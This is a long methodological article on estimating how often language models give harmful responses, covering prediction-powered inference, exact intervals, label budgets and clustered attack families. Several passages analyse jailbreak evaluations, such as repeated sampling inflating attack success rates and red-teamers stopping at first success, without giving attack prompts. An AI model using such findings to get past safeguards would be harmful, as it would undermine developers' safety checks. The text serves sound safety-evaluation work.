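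The usual two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper bound to 0.74%. The formulas in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) let the developer split the 5% differently between the two ends. When no label is harmful, the lower end is zero whatever the split. But the guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the split before seeing the labels.

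Small counts also matter at a harm rate of 4%. The new version's labelled set has 20 harmful responses, but only four are among the 470 responses that the judge did not flag. Four out of 470 is 0.9%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.2%. The judge left about 18,700 responses in the pool unflagged, so it could have missed between about 40 and 400 harmful responses. If 53.3% of the 1,300 flagged responses are harmful, that is between 6% and 37% of all harmful responses in the pool.

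### Exact intervals that still use the judge

Clopper–Pearson intervals are for yes-or-no outcomes, but the residual of a yes-or-no judge has three possible values. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) recommends an interval, based on Norbert Gaffke's 2005 work, that handles any known, finite set of values. For the lower end, the method adds one imaginary observation at the lowest possible value, averages the data with random weights many times, and takes the 2.5th percentile of those averages. For the upper end, it adds an observation at the highest possible value and takes the 97.5th percentile. With yes-or-no data, the result is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Nikos Vlassis and Philip Thomas proved in 2026 that the method's coverage is at least the nominal level for every sample size and distribution.

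Abraham compared Gaffke's interval with eight others on data with three equally spaced values, like the residuals −1, 0 and 1. With 30 observations, the lowest coverage across all the distributions tested was 95.4% for Gaffke's interval and 31.4% for the usual normal interval. The normal interval fails for the same reason as in the example with no harmful labels. If one value has a probability of 1/80 and another has the remaining 79/80, 30 draws miss the rare value 69% of the time, and the normal interval then has zero width. Gaffke's interval was about 13% wider on average.

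In the running example, suppose the developer fixed the judge's weight at 0.5 before collecting the labels. Each labelled response then contributes Y − 0.5f, which is 1 for a miss, 0.5 for a harmful response that the judge flagged, −0.5 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The developer calculates the interval for the average of these values, then adds half the judge's flag rate on the pool to both ends.

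| Method, new model version | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels only, normal approximation | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| Human labels only, Clopper–Pearson | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| PPI++, normal approximation | 2.9% to 5.6% |
| Judge at a fixed weight of 0.5, Gaffke | 2.9% to 5.9% |

The last row ignores sampling error in the judge's average on the pool, but including it barely changes either end of the interval. With 20 harmful responses, the exact method raises the upper end by only 0.3 points, and most of the benefit of using the judge remains.

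The guarantee requires independent observations, so it applies to a judge fixed in advance or fitted on a held-out split. Cross-fitted residuals depend on one another, so their interval is only approximate. If a developer needs a guaranteed bound, for example because a release decision depends on it, that is a good reason to use a held-out split, even though it leaves fewer labels for computing the interval.

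Better exact intervals may already exist. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) proposes an exact interval that also approaches the width of the normal interval in large samples, and calls Gaffke's interval the previous state of the art. Abraham's comparison did not include the new interval.

### When a judge makes the estimate worse

With few labels, noise in the estimated weight can make PPI++ less accurate than the human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact variance of PPI++ with an unlimited pool and a cross-fitted weight, where each half of the labels sets the weight for the other half.

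For normally distributed data, this result means that PPI++ beats using the labels alone only if the correlation between label and judge score exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 500 labels, the threshold is 0.06, which almost any useful judge would exceed.

PPI++ needs many more labels to be useful when harm is rare. With error rates of 2.9% and 20%, the general formula of Mani and colleagues implies that PPI++ needs about 85 labels to improve on the labels alone at a harm rate of 4%, about 300 at 1%, and about 2,600 at 0.1%. For normally distributed data with the same correlation as in the 1% case, fewer than 20 labels would be enough. The difference arises because the estimated weight depends almost entirely on the few responses that are both harmful and flagged. At a harm rate of 1%, a developer who needs 500 labels without a judge could use about 83 fewer with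 the judge and the best weight, but only about 30 fewer if they have to estimate the weight from halves of the labelled set.

The developer can't detect this problem from the interval. When the same labels set the weight and estimate the variance, the reported standard error can't be larger than the one for the labels alone, even if the judge is useless. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues on protein data, such intervals had only 87% coverage with 20 labels, even though the predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true values. Cross-fitting the weight raised coverage to that of intervals from the labels alone.

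Eyre and Madras saw similar losses when they estimated how often language models refuse requests. For one model, PPI++ had about 20% more error than the human labels alone, while for another it had about 30% less. The judge's scores varied twice as much for the second model. Scores typically vary little when events are rare, because a judge that flags few outputs gives nearly all of them the same score. The estimated weight has the variance of the scores in its denominator, so it becomes erratic when that variance is small. Eyre and Madras add a positive constant to the denominator, as in ridge regression, and choose it by cross-validation. This pulls the weight towards zero, and for the first model it gave about 10% less error than the labels alone.

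Plain PPI can fail too, because weak predictions can increase the number of labels needed. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which named the method, the deforestation study needed 40 labels to reject a hypothesis with predictions from a weak linear model, but only 35 without predictions.

Another remedy is to restrict the judge's estimated error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood, keeping each error rate inside a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgments, this reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separately for each group reduced the error by more than 30% when labels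 were scarcest.

The method accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, errors in the assumed false-positive rate cause most of the bias. At a harm rate of 4%, an error in the false-positive rate adds 24 times as much bias as an equal error in the miss rate. They also set their limits using the same labels as the estimate, which their theory does not cover. The approach looks promising for a rough estimate from a few dozen labels, but lower mean squared error does not guarantee a valid interval.

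### How many labels to collect

Chen and colleagues turn the variance of PPI++ into a formula for planning. Suppose the developer wants to show that the harm rate differs from some reference value, and the true difference is Δ. For an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, with a large pool, the number of labels needed is about

n = (1 − ρ²) × θ(1 − θ) × (2.80/Δ)².

If the new version's true rate is 4% and the developer wants to show that it is below 6%, the formula gives 754 labels without a judge and 449 with the judge from the example. The second figure rises to 456 if the pool is 20,000 rather than unlimited, so the 500 labels would be just enough.

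Comparing two versions takes many more labels because both estimates are uncertain. To detect a fall from 6% to 4%, the developer would need about 890 labels per version with the judge and 1,860 without it. The 500 labels per version in the running example were therefore too few to establish the improvement.

The developer has to guess ρ² before collecting the labels, and the miss rate is the hardest part to guess because a pilot of 100 labels would contain only about four harmful responses. If the judge misses 40% of harmful responses instead of 20%, ρ² falls from 0.40 to 0.25 and the number of labels needed rises from 449 to about 560. It makes sense to repeat the calculation with the highest miss rate that is plausible given the pilot.

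When the developer expects to find no harmful responses, the exact binomial bound directly gives the number of labels needed. The table shows how many randomly chosen responses the labellers would have to read, without finding a harmful one, to put a given 95% upper bound on the harm rate.

| Upper bound on the harm rate | Labels, none harmful | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
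| 0.5% | 598 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 999 hours |

Even a model that meets the target will often fail this test. If its true rate is half the bound, there is only a 22% chance that the labellers will find no harm. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about a thirteenth of the bound. A developer who expects a few harmful responses should therefore plan for a larger sample and use the Clopper–Pearson bound for the number the labellers find.

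When harm is rare, a judge barely reduces the number of labels needed if they are a simple random sample. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the judge in the example has a ρ² of about 0.02, so even with the best possible weight it would reduce that number by only about 2%. Labelling a larger share of the flagged outputs can reduce it much further, provided that the developer records each output's probability of being chosen for labelling.

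## Deciding which population of attacks the harm rate describes

The running example began with responses drawn at random from a month of conversations, so its harm rate described that month's responses. Most red-team collections are not a random sample of any population, because red-teamers and attack programs search for failures. They try many phrasings of a request, reuse the ones that work, drop the ones that don't, and often move on as soon as the model complies. If 9% of the outputs they collect are harmful, the developer still has to decide which population that 9% describes.

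### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability is defined only once someone has stated three things. The harm criterion determines which responses to a request count as a success. The distribution of attack goals specifies which harmful requests are of interest and how common each is. The attack conditions cover the rest, such as what the attacker knows, which tools they have and how the target model is configured. The developer must also state how individual attempts combine into a success.

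The number of attempts per request affects the harm rate and is easy to overlook. One published comparison reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG drew only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

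They also tested repeated sampling without any jailbreak, sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B unaltered and sampling 50 responses to each with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Company disclosures can be just as ambiguous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the share of bad responses could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. The card does not give that share, which is the figure users would care about because they receive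 individual responses.

### Which responses count as harmful

Human labels can correct a judge's errors but not a poor definition of harm. If the labellers' instructions define harm poorly, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the harm rate under that definition.

Many researchers do not write their own definition of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and only 5 developed their own. Most of the others took one from earlier work or relied on the evaluator model to determine what was harmful.

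Wan and colleagues compared eight evaluators on 1,040 responses from a single model and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 responses and rated 918 of those as failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator called harmful, so the estimated rate depended mostly on borderline cases.

Some of the disagreement was about whether an attack succeeds when the model does what the request asked, or only when the response could plausibly cause harm. Searching for refusal phrases is close to the first definition, and it gave a success rate of 6.5% across both models. The human rate was 4.6%, under a guideline that gave compliance more weight for weapons and hacking but required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news. One disputed response answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about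 pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

The choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison between models. The classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, gave Llama-2 a harm rate of 4.4% and Llama-3 a rate of 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave Llama-3 the higher rate. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful Llama-3 responses, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation. The moderation classifier flagged 32 apparent refusals from Llama-3, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Correcting both evaluators with the same human labels would remove the contradiction, but the corrected rates would depend on one annotator's judgment. Wan and colleagues describe those labels as a reference point, not ground truth.

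An evaluation set can also include requests that are not harmful to answer. The 160 requests were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI providers, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If labellers mark every compliant answer as harmful, cross-fitting will reproduce their mistake.

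### Pool, process and deployment

With the harm criterion settled, a red-team collection could be evidence about any of three rates:

- The pool rate is the share of harmful outputs among those the red-teamers collected.
- The process rate is the share they would get on average if similar red-teamers, with the same tools, instructions and budget, started again on the same model.
- The deployment rate is the share among the outputs that real users, including real attackers, will receive.

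A developer deciding whether to release a model probably cares most about the deployment rate. To compare two versions under attack, the developer needs the process rate. Labels drawn at random from the collection directly estimate only the pool rate.

### Why random labelling is enough for the pool rate

The earlier proof that cross-fitting is unbiased treated every output as an independent draw from one population. Survey statisticians have another approach, design-based inference, which treats the collected outputs and the label each would receive as fixed. The only source of chance is which outputs go to the labellers. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) explains this approach.

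An, Dagdoug and colleagues prove in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) that a cross-fitted estimate can be exactly unbiased in this setting with any learning algorithm. *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling* (2020) had already proposed a different exactly unbiased method.

The proof is short for the five-fold procedure in the running example. Suppose the developer has 20,500 outputs from red-teamers. The developer draws 500 at random for labelling and divides them at random into five folds of 100.

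1. Take fold 1, and hold fixed the 400 labelled outputs in the other folds. The judge fitted on those 400 is then a fixed function.
2. The remaining 20,100 outputs are the 100 in fold 1 and the 20,000 without labels. Because the draw was random, any 100 of the 20,100 were equally likely to end up in fold 1.
3. The judge's average score therefore has the same expected value on fold 1 as on the unlabelled outputs, and the two cancel in the estimate. That leaves the average human label in fold 1, which has an expected value equal to the harm rate among the 20,100.
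4. The 400 outputs were a random draw too, so over repeated draws the harm rate among the remaining 20,100 averages out to the pool rate.

In symbols, if f₋₁ is the judge fitted without fold 1,

E[ (average of f₋₁ over the unlabelled outputs) + (average of Y − f₋₁ over fold 1) ] = pool rate.

The same argument applies to the other four folds, so the mean of the five estimates is unbiased as well.

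The proof relies on the random draw of labels instead of an i.i.d. assumption, so it holds however the outputs entered the pool. It holds even if the red-teamers copied one attack a thousand times, stopped whenever they succeeded or deleted every failure.

To estimate the pool rate, the developer should assign outputs to folds individually at random, even if many are variants of the same attack. If all the labelled variants of an attack were in one fold, the judge for that fold would not have been trained on any of them, but it would have been trained on variants of many outputs in the unlabelled pool. Its average scores on the fold and on the pool might then no longer cancel. Keeping variants in the same fold is useful for claims about new attacks.

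The developer can also study all 20,500 outputs and tune the judge on them, provided this happens before the draw. The pool is fixed, so a judge built from it is fixed as well. Tuning on these outputs would not be safe for a claim about a wider population.

The proof requires the outputs for labelling to be drawn at random. If reviewers instead select outputs that look harmful, the developer needs to know each output's probability of being labelled and weight the results accordingly. Outputs with no chance of being labelled contribute nothing to the correction.

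### How stopping at the first success changes the pool rate

An unbiased estimate of the pool rate can still be a poor guide to how easy the model is to attack. Suppose red-teamers have an easy goal, where each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and a hard goal, where each attempt has a 5% chance. Averaged over the two goals, the chance of success is 27.5%.

If they try each goal until it succeeds, they need 2 attempts on average for the easy goal and 20 for the hard one. Over many repetitions, 2 of every 22 attempts succeed, so the pool rate is 9.1%. Most of the pool is failed attempts at the hard goal.

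The table shows how the pool rate changes with the procedure while the model and the attacks stay the same.

| Procedure | Pool rate | Share of goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per goal | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Ten attempts per goal, all kept | 27.5% | 70.0% |
| Stop at the first success or after ten attempts | 14.0% | 70.0% |
| Continue until success | 9.1% | 100% |
| Continue until success, keep only the successes | 100% | 100% |

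If the attacks to label were chosen at random, cross-fitting would estimate any of these pool rates without bias. But a developer who reported the 9.1% as the chance that an attack works would be wrong by a factor of three, and labelling more attacks would not correct the error.

Stopping rules can also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose one new version halves the chance of success on the easy goal, from 0.5 to 0.25. The average chance falls from 27.5% to 15%, but if the red-teamers continue until they succeed, the pool rate falls only from 9.1% to 8.3%. Suppose a second version instead halves the chance on the hard goal. The average falls only to 26.3%, but the pool rate drops to 4.8%. A developer comparing pool rates would choose the second version, although an attacker equally likely to pursue either goal would succeed much more often against it than against the first.

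Calculating a success rate for each goal separately does not solve the problem. A goal reached on the first attempt scores 100%, and one reached on the fourth scores 25%. Over many repetitions, such scores average 42.5%, which is too high because lucky early successes get too much weight.

The developer can recover the 27.5% by using only the first attempt at each goal, because red-teamers make that attempt before deciding whether to stop. This requires a log of every attempt in order, including the failures. It also measures only first attempts, which may be weaker than later ones because red-teamers learn as they go. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and keeping every output avoids the problem, but red-teamers must then keep working on goals they have already achieved.

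### Repeating the red-teaming process

The process rate depends on what would happen if the red-teaming started again. One campaign provides one observation of that, however many outputs it produces. Kaur argues the same for adaptive attacks, where an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each informed by the last response, has run one trial. An independent repetition needs a different operator or random seed, and no information shared between the runs.

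Suppose three teams independently run the same process and their pool rates are 6%, 9% and 15%. Five hundred labels per team would estimate each pool rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the process rate is much less certain. The mean is 10%, and a standard 95% interval based on three observations runs from zero to about 21%. Labelling every output from all three teams would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the teams.

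With only one team, the developer cannot estimate differences between teams. The usual standard error might be accurate if attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution of attacks, but that assumption is hard to defend when red-teamers copy whatever has just worked. For estimating a process rate, a second small campaign by new people is probably more useful than another thousand labels from the first campaign.

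### From the pool to deployment

Estimating the harm rate in deployment from a red-team pool is even harder, because the pool was not sampled from deployment. Survey researchers face a milder version of this problem with online volunteers and other nonprobability samples, where they don't control who takes part.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error of such a sample:

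sample average − population average = ρ_R × √((1 − s)/s) × σ.

Here s is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ_R is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ_R close to zero. Without random sampling, even a tiny correlation can cause a large error.

Suppose a deployed model gives 10 million responses in a month and 4% are harmful. The developer collects and labels 20,500 of them, but harmful responses are slightly more likely to be collected, with a ρ_R of 0.005. The formula gives an error of 0.005 × 22.1 × 0.196, or 2.2 percentage points, so the developer would report 6.2%. The usual standard error would be about 0.15 points. A random sample of about 82 responses would have been equally accurate on average.

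Meng estimated a correlation of the same size as the one in this example from a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, for willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump. At that level, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. ρ_R cannot be estimated from the sample alone, because the sample contains no data on the people who did not respond. An automated judge would not help the developer either, because labels from the collected responses can only correct the judge's errors on responses of that kind.

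Meng's formula assumes that the sample is part of the population. Red-team prompts usually are not part of deployment traffic, and red-teamers deliberately select for harm, so their prompts probably differ more from deployment traffic than a volunteer panel differs from the public.

Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, describe two ways to draw inferences about a population without random sampling. Quasi-randomisation estimates each unit's chance of being in the sample and uses that estimate to weight the results. The superpopulation approach models the outcome and predicts it for units outside the sample. Both require assumptions about the unseen part of the population. Weighting works best when a unit's chance of inclusion does not depend on its outcome after accounting for known characteristics, but checking this is "impossible in most applications".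 In red teaming we often know that inclusion does depend on the outcome, because people keep the attacks that worked.

Such adjustments have often worked poorly in surveys. Elliott and Valliant cite a review of 19 studies that gave the same questionnaire to a random sample and to an online nonprobability sample. Only one study found consistently equivalent results, and weighting generally did not reduce the differences by much.

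Chernozhukov and colleagues show that correcting the harm rate exactly for a different population requires the developer to know how much more or less common each kind of output is in deployment than in the pool. The chance of harm for each kind must also be the same in both. Suppose half the pool consists of role-play attacks, of which 20% succeed, and half of plain requests, of which 2% succeed. The pool rate is 11%. If 5% of attacks in deployment use role-play and the rest are plain requests, reweighting gives a rate of 2.9%.

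The accuracy of that figure depends on the 5% share, which the developer may have no way to find out. Even if the share is right, the red-teamers' role-play prompts were selected through a search, so they may work better than those of ordinary attackers. If real role-play attacks succeed only 5% of the time, the true rate is about 2.2%. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of attack that none of the red-teamers tried.

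Kaur shows that even finding no harm in a test set places no upper bound on the harm rate in deployment unless something links the test and deployment distributions. The model could fail on prompts that are very rare in the test set and very common in deployment. Kaur also compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.06 with the user queries. The benchmarks therefore differ from ordinary traffic, but this comparison doesn't show whether they differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

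A developer who wants the deployment rate should therefore label a random sample of deployment traffic, as in the running example. Before release, the closest substitute is a random sample of prompts that users sent to the previous version. Neither sample contains attacks that will only appear later, and both may contain very few serious attacks, which is why developers hire red-teamers.

### Searching for failures without a rate

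Red teaming can be useful without producing a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to red teaming used for measurement. They accept that it can also provide an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible and may reveal problems nobody had thought of. For that purpose, reusing successful attacks and stopping at the first success are sensible ways to save effort. A developer who finds that a model gives working instructions for a dangerous weapon can act on the finding without knowing whether this happens in 1% or 10% of attempts.

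The defence is weaker when the search finds nothing. One reproduced failure shows that a model can produce a harmful output, but no number of failed attempts shows that it can't. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model's harm rate on a benchmark is either 0.1% or 0.05%, getting no harmful outputs from 520 independent prompts raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the same result raises those odds by a factor of nearly 14.

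The value of a clean result from an adaptive campaign depends on how often the campaign would succeed against a dangerous model and how often against an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, which uses invented numbers, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, so one failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the rate against acceptable models were 85% instead, one failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make a failed campaign reassuring. Kaur recommends testing the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The campaign's success rate against acceptable models is harder to establish.

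A developer who wants both to search for attacks and to estimate a harm rate can do one after the other. The red-teamers first search however they like. The developer then takes the attacks they found, applies each to new goals drawn at random from a stated list, makes a fixed number of attempts and keeps every output. The goals must be new because the red-teamers chose these attacks for their success on the old ones. The resulting harm rate measures how often these attacks work on that list of goals. It does not cover attacks that the red-teamers failed to find.

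## When many attacks are variants of a few

Red-teamers usually reuse some ideas across attacks. A campaign with 20,000 outputs may contain only a few dozen ideas, each tried in hundreds of versions. The versions of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 labels from such a campaign can carry far less information than 500 labels from ordinary traffic. A judge that has learned from some versions of an attack will also recognise the others, which changes how the developer should use folds.

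### Where attack families come from

An attack family is a group of attacks with a common origin whose outcomes tend to agree. The most obvious source is a template, which is a fixed text, such as a role-play scenario, with a gap into which the red-teamer pastes different harmful requests. If the model accepts the scenario, it will probably answer most of the requests. Attack programs also produce families, by rewriting each seed prompt many times and building on the versions that come closest to success.

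In a multi-turn session, the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, so a model that has already given half of a dangerous procedure is more likely to give the rest. Individual red-teamers also tend to reuse the same few tricks.

Tests without attackers can also contain families of similar prompts. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests whether models refer people to professional help after they disclose symptoms of depression or anxiety, used five rephrasings of each questionnaire item. To compute standard errors, it averaged the results within each of 42 symptoms and treated the averages as 42 observations. This is cautious because it assumes that all the prompts about one symptom are perfectly correlated.

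Families of attacks can also be nested. If each red-teamer has three favourite templates, the developer could group the outputs by template or by red-teamer. Grouping by red-teamer is right for a claim about what new red-teamers would find, since a new person would bring new templates. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that inference from grouped data is unreliable unless the analyst knows at least approximately the true grouping. Red-teamers should therefore log the template, seed prompt and session behind every attempt, and whose idea it was.

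### What 500 correlated labels are worth

Suppose the labels come from families of m outputs each. Any two labels from the same family have correlation ρ, and labels from different families are independent. If σ² is the variance of one label, the total of a family's labels has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Adding up the families and dividing by n² gives

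Var(average label) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the bracketed expression the design effect, and econometricians call it the Moulton factor. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the term "design effect" to Leslie Kish.

If 500 labels come from 25 families of 20 attacks, and labels within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The labels then carry as much information as 500/6.7, or about 75, independent ones. At a harm rate of 4%, the standard error of the average of the human labels is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.88 if all 500 were independent.

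Labelling more outputs from the same families barely helps. As m grows, the effective number of independent labels approaches the number of families divided by ρ, which is 83 for 25 families. Finding more families helps much more, as the table shows for 500 labels and the same correlation.

| Families | Labels per family | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 6.7 | 75 |
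| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.3 | 385 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 |

The loss is greater when families differ in size. In the formula, m becomes the average family size, with each family weighted by its number of labels. If one family supplied 260 of the 500 labels and 24 others supplied ten each, m would be 140, and the labels would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Red-teaming easily produces this kind of imbalance.

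The 859 human labels behind the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark came from only 15 seed prompts. If responses to the same seed prompt had a correlation of 0.3, those labels would provide roughly as much information about new seed prompts as 48 independent labels.

The loss depends on what the developer wants to claim. Labels drawn individually at random from a finished collection are still close to independent draws, so the ordinary standard error is right for the pool rate. The design effect applies when the claim extends to new families, or when the developer first chose families and then labelled many outputs in each.

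### Four estimates from the same fifty families

Suppose a red-team pool has 20,000 unlabelled outputs in 50 families of 400. All the outputs in two families are harmful and the rest are harmless, so the harm rate is 4%. Humans have labelled 500 further outputs from these families, and the developer fits a judge to those labels in five folds.

The judge memorises families, so it scores an output correctly if it was trained on that output's family and labels every other output harmless. Real judges generalise better, but one fine-tuned on red-team data could easily learn to recognise a template instead of the harm in the response.

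First, suppose the 500 labels include ten from each of the 50 families and are divided among the folds at random. Each judge is trained on about eight outputs from every family, so it judges every family correctly. Its average over the pool is 4%, the correction term is zero, and the estimate is 4%.

This is the right answer for the pool. The reported standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96/20,000), or 0.14 points, because the residuals are all zero and only the pool scores vary. That figure is about twenty times too small for a claim about new families from the same process. Each family is either all harmful or all harmless, so the 20,000 scores amount to only 50 independent observations, and the standard error should be √(0.04 × 0.96/50), or 2.8 points.

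To keep variants together, a developer might put ten whole families in each fold and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Each judge is then fitted without any of the families in its held-out fold, so it classifies all the labelled outputs there as harmless, and the correction term is +4 points. But every judge also scores the whole pool. Four of the five judges were fitted on any given harmful family and flag all of it, so the pool average is 4/5 of 4%, or 3.2%. Adding the correction gives an estimate of 7.2%, almost double the true rate. With ten folds, the estimate would be 7.6%.

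The solution is to put each family's 400 unlabelled outputs in the same fold as its ten labelled ones, and to score them only with the judge fitted without that fold. No judge then flags anything, so the pool average is zero, the correction term is +4 points and the estimate is 4% again. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.88 points, which is still too small for new families because residuals within each family are correlated. Allowing for this brings it back to 2.8 points. This version also needs only one score per output instead of five.

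Now suppose the labellers covered only 25 of the families, with 20 labels in each, and one of those 25 is harmful. With random folds, every judge is fitted on examples from all 25 labelled families and scores them perfectly, so the correction term is zero. In the pool, the judges flag only the harmful family they were fitted on and miss the other harmful family, so the estimate is 2%, half the true rate.

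This result comes from bias rather than bad luck. If the developer chose the 25 families at random, they could include neither, one or both of the harmful families, giving an estimate of 0%, 2% or 4%. Over repeated draws, the estimate would average 2%. Assigning whole families to folds removes the bias, provided no judge scores an output from a family it was fitted on. The estimate here is then 4%, which is also its average over repeated draws. Its standard error for new families is 3.9 percentage points because only 25 families have labels.

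### Labelled and unlabelled outputs must be equally familiar

In all four cases, the human labels average 4%. The estimate is therefore 4%, plus the judges' average score on the pool, minus their average out-of-fold score on the labelled set.

| Labels and folds | Judges' average on the pool | Judges' average on the labelled set | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families labelled, random folds | 4% | 4% | 4% |
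| All families labelled, whole-family folds, every judge scores the whole pool | 3.2% | 0% | 7.2% |
| All families labelled, whole-family folds, only judges new to a family score it | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Half the families labelled, random folds | 2% | 4% | 2% |

As with double use, the bias is the expected difference between the judges' average scores on the labelled outputs and on the pool. Ordinary cross-fitting removes this bias when outputs are independent, but when outputs come in families, training a judge on some members of a family can strongly affect its scores on the others. The labelled outputs that a judge scores and the pool outputs must therefore come from families in its training data to the same extent.

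The judges used for the 7.2% estimate were trained on examples from the same families as 80% of the pool outputs they scored, but none of the labelled ones. For the 2% estimate, the training examples covered the families of all the labelled outputs but only half the pool outputs.

Drawing individual outputs at random for labelling, then assigning them to folds at random, satisfies the rule automatically, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's harm rate. The developer does not need to know what the families are if the claim is only about the pool.

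Cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts new data, has a similar problem. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) gives a criterion for when standard cross-validation suits correlated data and a correction for when it does not. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) applies such corrections to deep learning and emphasises the case where group effects differ between the training data, the validation data and the data to predict. This happens, for example, when a judge is validated on new variants of known attacks but used on new attacks.

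For the same reason, the judge in the example makes no errors with random folds but misses every harmful output with whole-family folds. A developer who plans to use the judge on the next campaign needs the whole-family result, because new red-teamers will bring attacks that the judge has not learned from.

No way of assigning folds can correct for an unrepresentative choice of families. If the developer labelled only templates from January and the pool also contains templates invented in February, the labels don't show how often the February ones work. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) points out that every method of this kind needs an assumption linking the unlabelled outcomes to the labelled ones. Randomly choosing which families to label provides that link.

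### Standard errors that count families

The usual remedy for correlated labels is to add up the deviations within each family before squaring them. For the human labels alone, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_g [ Σ (Y − θ̂) ]² ),

where the inner sum runs over the labelled outputs in family g and the outer sum over families. Deviations that agree within a family build up before the squaring, and deviations that disagree cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language-model tests with related questions, such as several questions about one passage. If scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the standard error is the same as before.

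Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the method to PPI++. A family may contain labelled outputs, unlabelled outputs or both, so the labelled set and the pool are no longer independent samples. For each family, they compute

T_g = Σ_labelled (Y − θ̂) − λ × [ Σ_labelled (f − f̄) − (n/N) × Σ_unlabelled (f − f̄) ],

where f̄ is the judge's average over all the outputs. The standard error is (1/n) × √(Σ T_g²).

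The last sum is easy to overlook because the pool adds little variance when outputs are independent. In the example with 50 families and random folds, the 20,000 pool scores behave like 50 observations and account for all the uncertainty. The formula groups them by family, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points instead of the 0.14 obtained by treating them as independent.

Broska and Howes tested the method on Japanese television news by estimating how often the sitting prime minister was on screen in 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts. Human annotators had labelled every frame, and the true share was 10.9%. A face-recognition system served as the judge and missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances. Neighbouring frames usually show the same scene, so the correlation within a broadcast was 0.71 for the human labels and 0.50 for the system's errors.

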